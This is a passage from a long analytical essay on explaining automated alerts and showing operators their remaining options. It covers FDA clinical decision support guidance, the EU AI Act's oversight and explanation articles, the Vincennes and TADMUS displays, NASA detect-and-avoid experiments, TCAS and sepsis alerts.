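The developers could fix all three problems without changing any of the software's predictions. The software would then no longer be regulated as a device, but its accuracy would be unchanged. That may be acceptable if doctors use the new information to catch its mistakes, but if they don't, the company has only replaced a regulator's review with documentation.

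The FDA could check whether software meets the criterion by testing it on its intended users, and its guidance mentions that developers may need to do usability testing. But at a March 2026 town hall, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency has no specific recommendations on what testing would show this, though it may ask for such evidence if it has doubts. An obvious test would be to give doctors some recommendations that the developers know are wrong and count how many the doctors reject.

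At the same event, an official confirmed that software built on a large language model can qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. The reasons such a model gives may not reflect how it reached its recommendation, but most items on the FDA's list don't depend on trusting those reasons. A doctor can check whether the potassium result in the output matches the record, and whether the cited study exists, without knowing how the model works.

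The FDA also warns against information overload. It recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate. For the sepsis alert, this would presumably mean showing the three readings on the screen and linking to the validation studies.

### Lists of options, and the case of a single option

The third criterion comes close to requiring software to show options. Software passes if it offers a list of treatments, a ranked list or a list of next steps, as long as the maker doesn't intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails.

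According to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note*, the FDA said in its 2022 guidance that a single answer may cause automation bias where a list of options would not. This is plausible because a doctor given three treatments has to choose between them, though she may just pick the first.

These lists also differ from the options still available on a ward. They contain treatments that suit the patient's condition, but the FDA doesn't ask whether the hospital can provide them tonight or how long each would take.

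A rule that favours lists also gives developers who want to stay outside device regulation a reason to add a second, worse option when only one treatment is appropriate. In January 2026, the FDA addressed this by announcing enforcement discretion: it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation in these cases, if the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change its policy without Congress.

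FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revised guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies survive and says the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. The FDA's examples mostly support Covington's reading, because the new discretion covers only software that fails the third criterion but meets the others.

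| Software in the FDA's examples | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of treatments for kidney failure, matched to guidelines | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
| Risk score for future heart problems | A device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules | One output, which is clinically appropriate |
| The same score for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Too little time to review the basis |
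| Follow-up options after a mammogram, with undisclosed inputs | Regulated device | Nobody can review the basis |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Regulated device | Specific diagnosis and too little time |

### When there is no time to review

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also reasons that urgency increases automation bias, because people can't properly consider other information.

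In its 2022 guidance, the FDA counted time pressure under both the third and fourth criteria, as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains. In the 2026 version, it counts only under the fourth. This changes little for an urgent alert, because enforcement discretion applies only to failures under the third criterion, so software that leaves no time for review still can't benefit from it.

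FDA officials told the town hall that neither an alert nor an acute-care setting automatically makes software a device, and that software giving some warnings about harm within 24 hours may not count as one either. It depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. An alert that a patient is due for a blood test next week, for example, leaves plenty of time.

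The FDA classes alarms like the sepsis alert as devices and names sepsis in one of its examples. The alert also fails the first criterion because it uses a rise in heart rate over several hours, and the FDA treats repeated measurements from a sensor as a pattern. Another FDA example is software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. Routine vital signs from separate clinical visits generally don't count as a pattern, though the agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling.

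"Heart rate up from 88 to 118 since 22:00" is the most useful line in the alert because it gives the nurse something to check. But a system that works out such trends from sensor readings is a device, however clearly it reports them. Its maker then has to deal with the FDA's device rules, even if the system provides all the explanations recommended for staying outside them.

A decent argument for this arrangement is that if the nurse can't check the software when she uses it, somebody else should check it beforehand, and the FDA is better placed to do so than she is. The alert may still come with a good explanation, but its safety shouldn't depend on her having time to read it.

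The argument is less convincing if it assumes that review is a single task. Reviewing an alert means checking the patient and checking the algorithm, and these take very different amounts of time. Suppose the patient will come to harm in 60 minutes without treatment, and arranging treatment takes 40. The nurse has

60 − 40 = 20 minutes to spare.

The nurse can repeat the readings in five minutes and have 15 left. Reading three validation studies at half an hour each would take 90 minutes, far more than the 20 she has. But a hospital committee could read the studies before the software goes live, and the nurse would then only need to check the patient. By this reasoning, the part of an urgent recommendation that matters most at the bedside can be open to independent review.

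The FDA could reply that a nurse with eight patients doesn't really have the 20 minutes that look spare on paper. It could also point out that its strict reading doesn't ban the alert. Wrongly labeling an alert a "device" makes extra work for the company, but wrongly exempting it could leave a hospital relying on unreviewed sepsis alarms. That seems a good enough reason to err on the strict side, at least for conditions that can kill within hours.

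### Who explains to whom under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across many industries and imposes duties directly, where the American exemption offers a reward. Its main duties on explanation cover systems that it classes as high-risk. They fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. For the sepsis alert, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. (The Act also has a legal term "operator", which includes deployers. The operator here is still the nurse.)

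The provider's first duty is to the hospital that deploys its system. Article 13, reproduced in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, but the Article doesn't require each recommendation to state the detected signal. A company might argue that a good manual is enough for a simple score, and a hospital might answer that nobody can interpret "sepsis risk: high" without knowing which readings caused it; the wording doesn't clearly rule out either position.

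Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
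- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

The fourth item gives the overseer authority over the software, which the American test doesn't include. A nurse can ignore a sepsis alert she disagrees with, but Article 14 doesn't give her the permission she needs to take blood or wake a doctor when she agrees with it. The stop button is valuable on a machine that acts by itself, but it is similarly limited here, because stopping software that only gives advice just leaves the ward without that advice.

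The item on automation bias is also weaker than it may appear, because it requires only awareness. A company could try to comply by printing "Do not rely solely on this alert" under every message, and the nurse would probably stop noticing it after a week. Romeo and Conti's review suggests that an easy way to repeat a reading should help more than another warning.

Article 14 does require an actual check in one case. When certain systems identify a person from biometric data, such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each checker wrongly accepts a false match one time in ten, independently of the other, both will accept it one time in a hundred. Two people who trust the same system are unlikely to be fully independent, but they should still catch more errors than one. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement,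 migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although false matches in those fields can have very serious consequences.

The EU rules barely address how much time a person has to review a recommendation. The FDA treats urgent recommendations as a separate category because the person can't review them in time, but the EU has no such category. Oversight must fit the risks and the "context of use", which could cover urgency, but each provider must decide what that requires for an alert that gives a nurse 20 minutes to act.

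Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must assign oversight to competent people, not just whoever is on shift. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, it must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it puts a high-risk system into service. These duties could help the nurse more than a longer message would. Training is the right time for her to learn how often the alert is wrong and whom she may call when she believes it.

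### The patient's explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

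This explanation comes after the decision, so it has a different purpose from an alert. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan on the advice of a scoring system. A useful answer might be: "The system gave your application a low score because it found two missed payments in March. A loan officer looked at the score and refused the application." If the applicant has proof that she made those payments, she can challenge the refusal. A diagram of the scoring model would not help her, and neither would a list of the options the bank still had when it decided.

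The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in employment, education and credit. It excludes critical infrastructure systems, although Annex III lists them. A sepsis alert would normally count as high-risk under the medical device law listed in Annex I, so patients would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. But emergency triage systems can also fall under Annex III, so a hospital that used the same alert for triage might owe patients an explanation.

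| Rule | Who explains | To whom | Detected signal | Remaining options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Software company, if it wants the exemption | Health professional | Largely, through facts about the patient | A list of treatments, but not their availability |
| EU Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Only as far as interpreting the output needs it | No |
| EU Article 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | Only as far as interpreting the output needs it | Only the options to override or stop the system |
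| EU Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Probably, among the "main elements" | No |

### The delay, and what falls outside the Act

Most of these European duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The sepsis alert would probably fall under the later date, so a hospital that installs it in October 2026 would have nearly two years before the high-risk duties apply.

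The Omnibus also changed which law covers AI in factory machines. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, applying the AI Act and the machinery regulation together might have led to overlaps, so machines now come mainly under the machinery regulation. The European Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to that regulation, including those in Articles 13 and 14, but the Commission's list does not include Article 26. A machine's maker would therefore have to design it for human oversight, but the factory's duty to choose competent overseers would have to come from other law, such as workplace safety law.

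The same amendment changes the EU's aviation safety law. AI inside an aircraft falls mainly under that law, so any rules on how alerts must be explained to pilots are likely to come from the EU Aviation Safety Agency. Those rules would not apply to a hospital's sepsis alert.

Britain is outside the AI Act, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has published guidance on explaining AI decisions in everyday language and on training the staff who use the systems. For the sepsis alert, this suggests preparing one explanation for nurses to learn before they start using it and another that a patient could follow afterwards. The hospital would still have to decide what to show on the screen during the night.

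### Does a required explanation inform anyone?

The strongest reasons for these rules concern people who want to contest a decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision made by an obscure algorithm, and that the companies using such algorithms escape proper scrutiny. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

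The case for explaining a decision to the person it affects is fairly strong even if explanations don't help operators. A rejected loan applicant has weeks to think and a strong motive to find any mistake. She also knows facts the system lacks, such as whether she made the payment in March. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has a few minutes, seven other patients and no personal reason to distrust the software, so evidence that explanations help the applicant would not show that they help the nurse.

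The right may be narrow even for the applicant. An AlgoSoc commentary on Article 86 argues that its practical impact may be limited, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already provides an equivalent right.

Critics worry that the rules for operators will mostly reassure people. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker, Walter, complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and assume they can stop worrying about a system once a human looks it over. But humans don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

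An explanation could make that worse. Suppose the company adds a fluent paragraph of reasons to each sepsis alert. In response, the hospital's managers cut back their own checks of the alerts' accuracy. The nurse finds the paragraph convincing and repeats the readings less often. If an alert turns out to be wrong, the company can point out that it gave reasons and that she had the power to override the alert. Everyone has complied with the rules, but the patient is worse off than with an alert that read only "check this patient". Whether this happens often is an empirical question, but nothing in Articles 13 and 14 would clearly prevent it.

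*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes a proposal by a researcher named Green to shift the main responsibility for guarding against bad AI systems from individual operators to institutions. An institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and a democratic process would then review and approve it.

The FDA already relies partly on institutional review for sepsis alarms. It regulates the software because it does not count on the nurse to review urgent advice. A regulator can check how often the alert is right across thousands of patients, but it can't know that one patient's heart rate rose because he had just walked back from the bathroom. The nurse can find that out in a minute if the alert shows that heart rate triggered it.

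Regulators could require less explanation overall but more that people can use. For a sepsis alert, for example, the company would have to give the hospital its validation results, and the hospital would evaluate the software before switching it on. The nurse would get the readings that triggered the alert and a quick way to retake them. None of this would count as oversight until the company showed that nurses using the alert can catch it when it is wrong.

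## Displays of the remaining options on warships and in aircraft control

Since the 1990s, designers of military and aviation displays have worked on how to show operators what they can still do when an alert arrives, which laws on medical software and AI barely address. The US Navy built a screen that shows a ship's officers which responses are still possible and when each one expires. NASA tested screens that show the pilot of an uncrewed aircraft which headings and altitudes would bring it too close to other traffic. Airliners, by contrast, carry a system that just tells the pilot to climb or descend.

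### The airliner that the Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way to Dubai, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

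According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and he had less than a minute to make the decision.

Near the end of that time, his officers told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, when it was actually climbing. Small readouts on the officers' consoles showed the correct altitude from the ship's radar, but the large screens that the captain used could not show altitude in real time. He was also busy with the gunboats, so he relied on what people told him. His adviser on air threats passed on the report of a descent without checking the readout in front of him.

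The investigators never fully explained the false report. A medical team suggested that the sailor who kept repeating it was so sure he was watching an attack that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), traces the report to the way the ship's computer numbered aircraft. The computer had given Flight 655 a new number and assigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew correctly answered that 4474 was descending.

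The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that the same aircraft was an airliner, because it was climbing gradually and sending out none of the radar signals he would expect from an F-14. But he assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had better information, and he kept his conclusion to himself.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe thought it unlikely that this one fact would have settled the question, because an attacker could also have been flying at that height. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. An invented calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose Rogers already thought it 80% likely that the aircraft was hostile. Suppose also that 70% of attackers would be descending at that point, but only 10% of airliners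 that had just taken off. After a report of a descent, the probability that the aircraft is hostile is

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97%.

After a report of a climb, it is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 57%.

A captain willing to fire when 57% sure would fire whether or not he had the right altitude, which is roughly Crowe's view, but one who wanted to be 90% sure would hold fire if he had the right altitude.

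Crowe nevertheless recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and that it find a way to separate crucial information from the rest so that officers wouldn't have to keep switching between displays.

### A panel for the evidence and a panel for the options

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who decide whether a ship fires.

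The researchers first tested experienced officers on existing equipment in a simulator. The officers made several mistakes like those on the Vincennes. They mixed up contact numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered a climbing contact as a descending one. Some kept their first judgement of a contact throughout the scenario, regardless of new information. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure in time.

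The prototype's "basis for assessment" panel deals with the question of what a contact is. It displays the computer's current assessment, threat or non-threat, and lists the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer has to make in order to accept it. The officer can switch to the other assessment and see how well the same data support that one. For Flight 655, facts from the investigation and from Cox's history would fill the panel roughly like this:

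| Assessment: threat | |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Took off from an airfield that the military also uses; heading for the ship; no answer to radio warnings; one military identification signal |
| Evidence against | Climbing; civilian identification signal; inside a commercial air corridor; no F-14 radar signals |
| Assumptions | The military signal came from this aircraft; its crew heard the warnings and ignored them |

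The row of assumptions may be the most useful, because an officer can sometimes test them. Morrison and colleagues describe a contact that is a threat only if it carries a weapon, and a friendly aircraft could fly over to check. On the Vincennes, someone could have asked whether the military signal had appeared more than once. It appeared only once, and it probably came from an aircraft on the ground.

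But every item in the table has both an innocent and a hostile explanation. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might fly in an air corridor or send a civilian signal as a disguise. A list like this can stop an officer from forgetting the evidence against an attack, but it doesn't show how much each item should count.

The other panel, the "response manager", shows the remaining options. It draws each response that the ship's orders prescribe for a contact as a bar on a scale of distance. The ends of the bar mark the earliest and latest points at which the response would be effective. A pointer moves along the scale as the contact approaches, and colours distinguish the actions the crew has taken from those it hasn't.

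Suppose, with invented distances, that the bar for a radio warning runs from 30 nautical miles to 15, and the bar for readying the ship's defences runs from 20 to 10. A contact is 24 miles away and approaching at 6 miles a minute. The crew then has

(24 − 15) / 6 = 1.5 minutes

to give the warning, and the second bar begins in 40 seconds. If the contact speeds up to 8 miles a minute, the time left for the warning drops to 68 seconds. The bars stay the same length on the screen, so the officer has to judge from the speed of the pointer how fast the time is running out. A countdown beside each bar would have done the arithmetic for him.

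Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a "command" display, which gives instructions without reasons, from a "status" display, which includes the reasons. The response manager combines the two. The label on a bar names the action, and the pointer's position shows why the action makes sense now. The researchers wanted to leave the decision with the officers because the consequences were so serious that an officer should be able to check a recommendation before acting on it.

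This kind of explanation can also help people other than the one giving the order. In one test, a commanding officer heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the display of the contact's recent movements and immediately saw why, so they didn't have to spend time discussing it.

### Eight teams in a simulated control room

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight teams of expert naval officers. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with their usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. In each mission, many contacts appeared in a short time, and a lot of them were hard to identify.

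At set times, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the mission. By the end there was no real difference, probably because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. The early advantage matters because a crew that recognises a problem sooner still has more ways to respond.

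The teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They issued warnings to about as many contacts as before and aimed radar at about as many. Some of the experts thought those two counts meant little, because a commander who understands the situation well may sensibly avoid provoking an ambiguous contact.

The most convincing evidence that the officers used the display comes from their conversations. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clarify something. With the prototype, teams asked less often about a contact's speed, altitude or identity, all of which it displayed. They asked where a contact was on the map as often as before, and the tested version had no link to the map. They also kept asking how contacts had responded to warnings, which it didn't show. If the teams had improved only because they had a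 new tool, all these questions would presumably have declined alike.

The missing link to the map matters because of what happened with contact 4474. A panel that correctly describes the wrong aircraft could make an officer more confident in a mistake. If the officer can touch the aircraft's symbol on the map to select it, nobody has to remember or pass on its number. The officers asked for this link, and the researchers added it to the next version, along with an arrow showing whether a contact is climbing or descending.

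The results are weaker evidence about each of the two panels separately, because the researchers didn't have the resources to test the parts of the display one by one. The gains may have come mainly from the clearer layout of basic data. The officers looked most often at the top half of the screen, which held that data and the response manager. They used the basis for assessment less, but rated it as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

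The evaluation counted defensive actions against real threats, but it also reports no count of friendly or neutral aircraft that the teams engaged by mistake, which was the problem that prompted the programme. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, and listing the contrary evidence is unlikely to have made them more common. Still, a display that speeds up defensive action could also speed up action against an airliner. Testing for this would require some missions in which the contact that looks most threatening turns out to be harmless.

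### Staying well clear of other aircraft

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft is on the ground and can't look out of a window for other traffic. Instead, a detect-and-avoid system tracks nearby aircraft with sensors, predicts whether any will come too close, and shows the pilot the result. The pilot chooses a manoeuvre, normally asks an air traffic controller to approve it, and sends it to the aircraft.

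"Too close" has an exact definition, called losing well clear. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, a NASA report, give it in simplified form. Two aircraft lose well clear when three conditions hold together: they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally, their heights differ by less than 450 feet, and a quantity called modified tau is under 35 seconds. If *r* is the distance between the aircraft, *v* the speed at which it is shrinking and *D* is 4,000 feet,

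modified tau = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* × *v*).

This is roughly the time until the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other. The system raises its alerts before that point, with a small extra margin for error:

| Alert | Spoken message | Time before losing well clear | Predicted gap, horizontal and vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate | None | 85 seconds | Under 1.5 nautical miles and 1,200 feet |
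| Preventive | "Traffic, Monitor" | 75 seconds | Under 1 mile and 700 feet |
| Corrective | "Traffic, Separate" | 75 seconds | Under 0.75 miles and 450 feet |
| Warning | "Traffic, Maneuver Now" | 25 seconds | Under 0.75 miles and 450 feet |

Messages such as "Traffic, Separate" are instructions to act, but they don't specify a manoeuvre. The system draws coloured bands over the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, with headings shown around the aircraft's symbol and altitudes along a scale. The gaps between the bands are the pilot's remaining options.

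### One encounter, second by second

Suppose a remotely piloted aircraft flies at 200 feet a second (about 120 knots) and another aircraft flies straight at it, at the same height, at 300 feet a second. The gap closes at 500 feet a second, and by the formula they lose well clear when they are about 18,400 feet, or three nautical miles, apart. The corrective alert comes 75 seconds before they lose well clear, at about 9 nautical miles, and the warning comes 25 seconds before they lose well clear, at about 5 nautical miles.

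At the corrective alert, a turn of 12 degrees is enough. The two aircraft will pass each other in about 112 seconds, and the turn moves the aircraft sideways at about 42 feet a second. That creates a gap of about 4,700 feet, just over the 0.75 miles that the system requires. The bands therefore cover 12 degrees on either side of the nose. If the pilot does nothing until the warning, the turn must be about 21 degrees. The pilot would see the bands spread outwards as the other aircraft approached.

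Altitude options disappear faster. To climb 450 feet in time, the aircraft needs a rate of 360 feet a minute if it starts at the corrective alert, with 75 seconds left, and 1,080 if it starts at the warning, with 25 seconds left. If the pilot first needs 20 seconds to pick a manoeuvre and reach the controller, 55 seconds remain for the climb after the corrective alert, but only five after the warning. Climbing 450 feet in five seconds would take a rate of 5,400 feet a minute, which an aircraft this slow is unlikely to manage. A good display would then remove the climb from the pilot's options, or at least show the climb rate it needs. Otherwise it offers one of the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

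### NASA's comparison of four displays

Mueller and colleagues tested how much guidance pilots need beyond the alerts. Sixteen military pilots of remotely piloted aircraft, with an average of 1,100 hours flying them, each flew four simulated missions, using a different display for each. They met six to eight other aircraft per mission and had to clear their manoeuvres with a controller who was told not to refuse.

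All four displays gave the same alerts and the position, direction and relative height of other aircraft. They differed in what they showed about the options.

| Display | Guidance on options | Conflicts in which the pilot lost well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | None | Just under 20% |
| Vector planner | An arrow that the pilot turns to test a heading, and a list of altitudes to test | About 10% |
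| Stratway+ | Bands in one colour, always visible | 6% |
| Omni Bands | Bands that show how serious the conflict would be, always visible | 4% |

These figures leave out losses that the researchers did not blame on the pilot, such as those in which the other aircraft turned at the last moment.

The difference between the first display and the last is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0011). Stratway+ also did significantly better than information only (p = 0.0159), though that result is less certain because the researchers made six comparisons. The report recommends bands and describes them as significantly better than the alternatives, but its figures don't support that for the vector planner (p = 0.0902 against Omni Bands and 0.5569 against Stratway+). The test also doesn't account for the same pilots having flown all four displays, which probably makes real differences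 harder to detect, so the bands may well be better than the arrow even though the experiment doesn't establish it.

The vector planner and the bands contain much the same information, but with the vector planner the pilot has to turn an arrow to each heading in turn and look at the colour. Mueller and colleagues estimate that this added no more than three to five seconds on average compared with the bands. In the encounter above, the aircraft get 1,500 to 2,500 feet closer in that time. Two pilots with the arrow also lost well clear because they executed a good manoeuvre too slowly, more pilots than with any other display.

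Earlier NASA work had supported the same conclusion. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which a basic information display led to slower responses and more losses of separation than a display with manoeuvre guidance. In *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015), nine pilots used four displays with different levels of guidance and spent the least time carrying out a manoeuvre when the guidance was integrated.

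In the NASA experiment, extra guidance helped pilots with both long and short warnings. When the first reliable alert came 70 to 80 seconds ahead, pilots with information only lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, against 8 of 96 with the other displays. When it came less than 10 seconds ahead, pilots with information only lost well clear 73% of the time, against 45% with the other displays. No pilot can read a display, choose a heading and talk to a controller in ten seconds, but pilots with bands could watch the red area grow towards their current heading before any alert sounded, so they were ready to act when it did. The late encounters include those in which the other aircraft manoeuvred unexpectedly, so the two groups may not have faced equally hard cases.

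Guidance also helped after the danger seemed to be over. Some pilots avoided the other aircraft, then turned back to their route too soon and into a new conflict. The bands could prevent this second mistake by showing that the old heading was still blocked. A better-worded alert would not have prevented it, because the alert had already served its purpose. Two pilots with bands still turned back too soon, possibly because the system's model of how the aircraft turns didn't match the simulated aircraft.

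The pilots were professionals but had never used such a display in civil airspace, and the researchers scripted the encounters to be far more frequent than in real flying. A pilot who sees one conflict a month may be slower to react than one who expects seven in an hour. These limitations should affect the percentages more than the comparison between displays.

### Bands or a single route

Bands show the pilot which headings to avoid and let her choose among the rest. A system could go further and propose a single route. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, showed nine professional remote pilots videos of bands from a standard called ACAS Xu and of routes from a newer system. Eight preferred the routes and the ninth had no preference. The pilots also gave the route system higher scores for competence and trust,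 and rated the encounters as less risky with it.

These results are opinions about videos, from people who did not fly the routes. A pilot may trust a route more because it looks decisive, and the study can't show whether she would notice a bad one. However, some evidence suggests that direct instructions improve performance. In an earlier experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, recommending a specific manoeuvre significantly reduced losses of separation, and so did a tool for trying out manoeuvres.

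A single route also makes the pilot's behaviour easier to predict, which matters because designers of an avoidance system have to make assumptions about how pilots will respond. With bands, one pilot can turn 15 degrees and another 40 while both follow the guidance. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty may make the ACAS Xu guidance less than optimal.

A plain band doesn't show which of the open headings are better. Researchers on emergency response use the term "option awareness" for knowing how the available options compare, as distinct from knowing the situation. Suppose a dispatcher has a warehouse fire and two free fire engines. With invented costs, sending one engine costs 10 if the fire is ordinary and 100 if the warehouse holds chemicals, while sending both costs 25 in either case. A display of the situation would show the fire, the engines and perhaps a 20% chance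 of chemicals. A display of the options would also show that sending one engine costs 28 on average and sending two costs 25, and that sending one has a much worse worst case. The dispatcher could work this out herself, but probably not while another call is coming in.

The Omni Bands are a small step in this direction because, unlike Stratway+, they mark some conflicts as worse than others. In the encounter above, a turn of 12 to 16 degrees would avoid the conflict but still bring the aircraft close enough for a preventive alert, so the Omni Bands would mark those headings with a dashed line. The pilots did slightly better with the graded bands than with the plain ones (4% against 6%), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.2067).

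### When a command is better

Some detect-and-avoid systems use both methods and switch between them as time runs out. Such a system can offer guidance for staying well clear and, closer to a collision, shorter-term "resolution advisories" (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024, *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*). These advisories specify which manoeuvre the pilot should make.

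The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners first announces that another aircraft is near. If the two aircraft keep converging, it speaks a command such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", usually in the last half minute or so before they would meet. The pilots can see the other aircraft on a display, but TCAS gives no reason for the command and offers no alternatives.

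One reason for this is the lack of time. Another is that each pilot's best option depends on what the other pilot does. If two airliners approach each other at the same height, climbing and descending may look equally safe from either cockpit. If each pilot picked one at random, they would choose the same direction half the time and stay on a collision course. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units communicate and give opposite commands. Even a clear display of all the options wouldn't coordinate the pilots' choices.

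The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works only if both crews obey it. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the passenger jet to descend. Moments later, its TCAS commanded a climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS commanded a descent. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

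The Russian crew had two contradictory instructions and were given no reasons for either. A very short explanation, such as "Climb. The other aircraft is descending," might have helped, because it contains the one fact that decides between the instructions and takes about two seconds to say. But the crew would still have had to take it in and overrule a controller in those seconds. A rule that every crew learns in advance is more reliable, and aviation authorities afterwards made it clearer that pilots should follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. Engineers who write alarm records for chemical plants similarly work out the reasons and the response before the emergency.

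How good a command has to be depends on the chance that the operator could finish comparing the options. Suppose that a command is right 95% of the time. A pilot who compares the options herself is right 98% of the time if she finishes, and fails if she doesn't. Showing her the options is then better only if she finishes more than

0.95 / 0.98 = 97%

of the time. With 75 seconds she might, but with 15 she almost certainly won't. If the commands are right only 70% of the time, she needs to finish in just 71% of cases, so even a rushed look at the options may be worth it.

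The captain of the Vincennes had about as little time as an airline crew sometimes has, but a command from the computer would have been much harder to justify. TCAS works from the positions and heights of two aircraft, which it can measure. The Vincennes crew had to work out what kind of aircraft was approaching and what its pilot intended. Crowe noted that no one had ever claimed the ship's radar system could identify types of aircraft. An unnecessary climb also does an airliner very little harm, whereas a missile strike can't be undone.

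## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Doctors who suspect sepsis usually have hours to decide what to do, far longer than the roughly four minutes the captain of the Vincennes had, but they too must act on signs that could have another explanation. Fever and a fast heart rate are common in other conditions, as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* points out, and each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%. About 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and roughly 350,000 die from it, according to official figures in IBTimes UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital*.

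The main treatment for sepsis is antibiotics and fluids, which any hospital can provide. Doctors can't give them to everyone with a fever, partly because extra antibiotics can lead to drug-resistant infections. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* raises this risk for sepsis screening in general. So hospitals want software that finds the right patients early, and staff who respond to its alerts. They have installed several such systems, and the share of alerts that staff answer has ranged from under one in ten to nearly nine in ten.

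### One alert, from the records to the bedside

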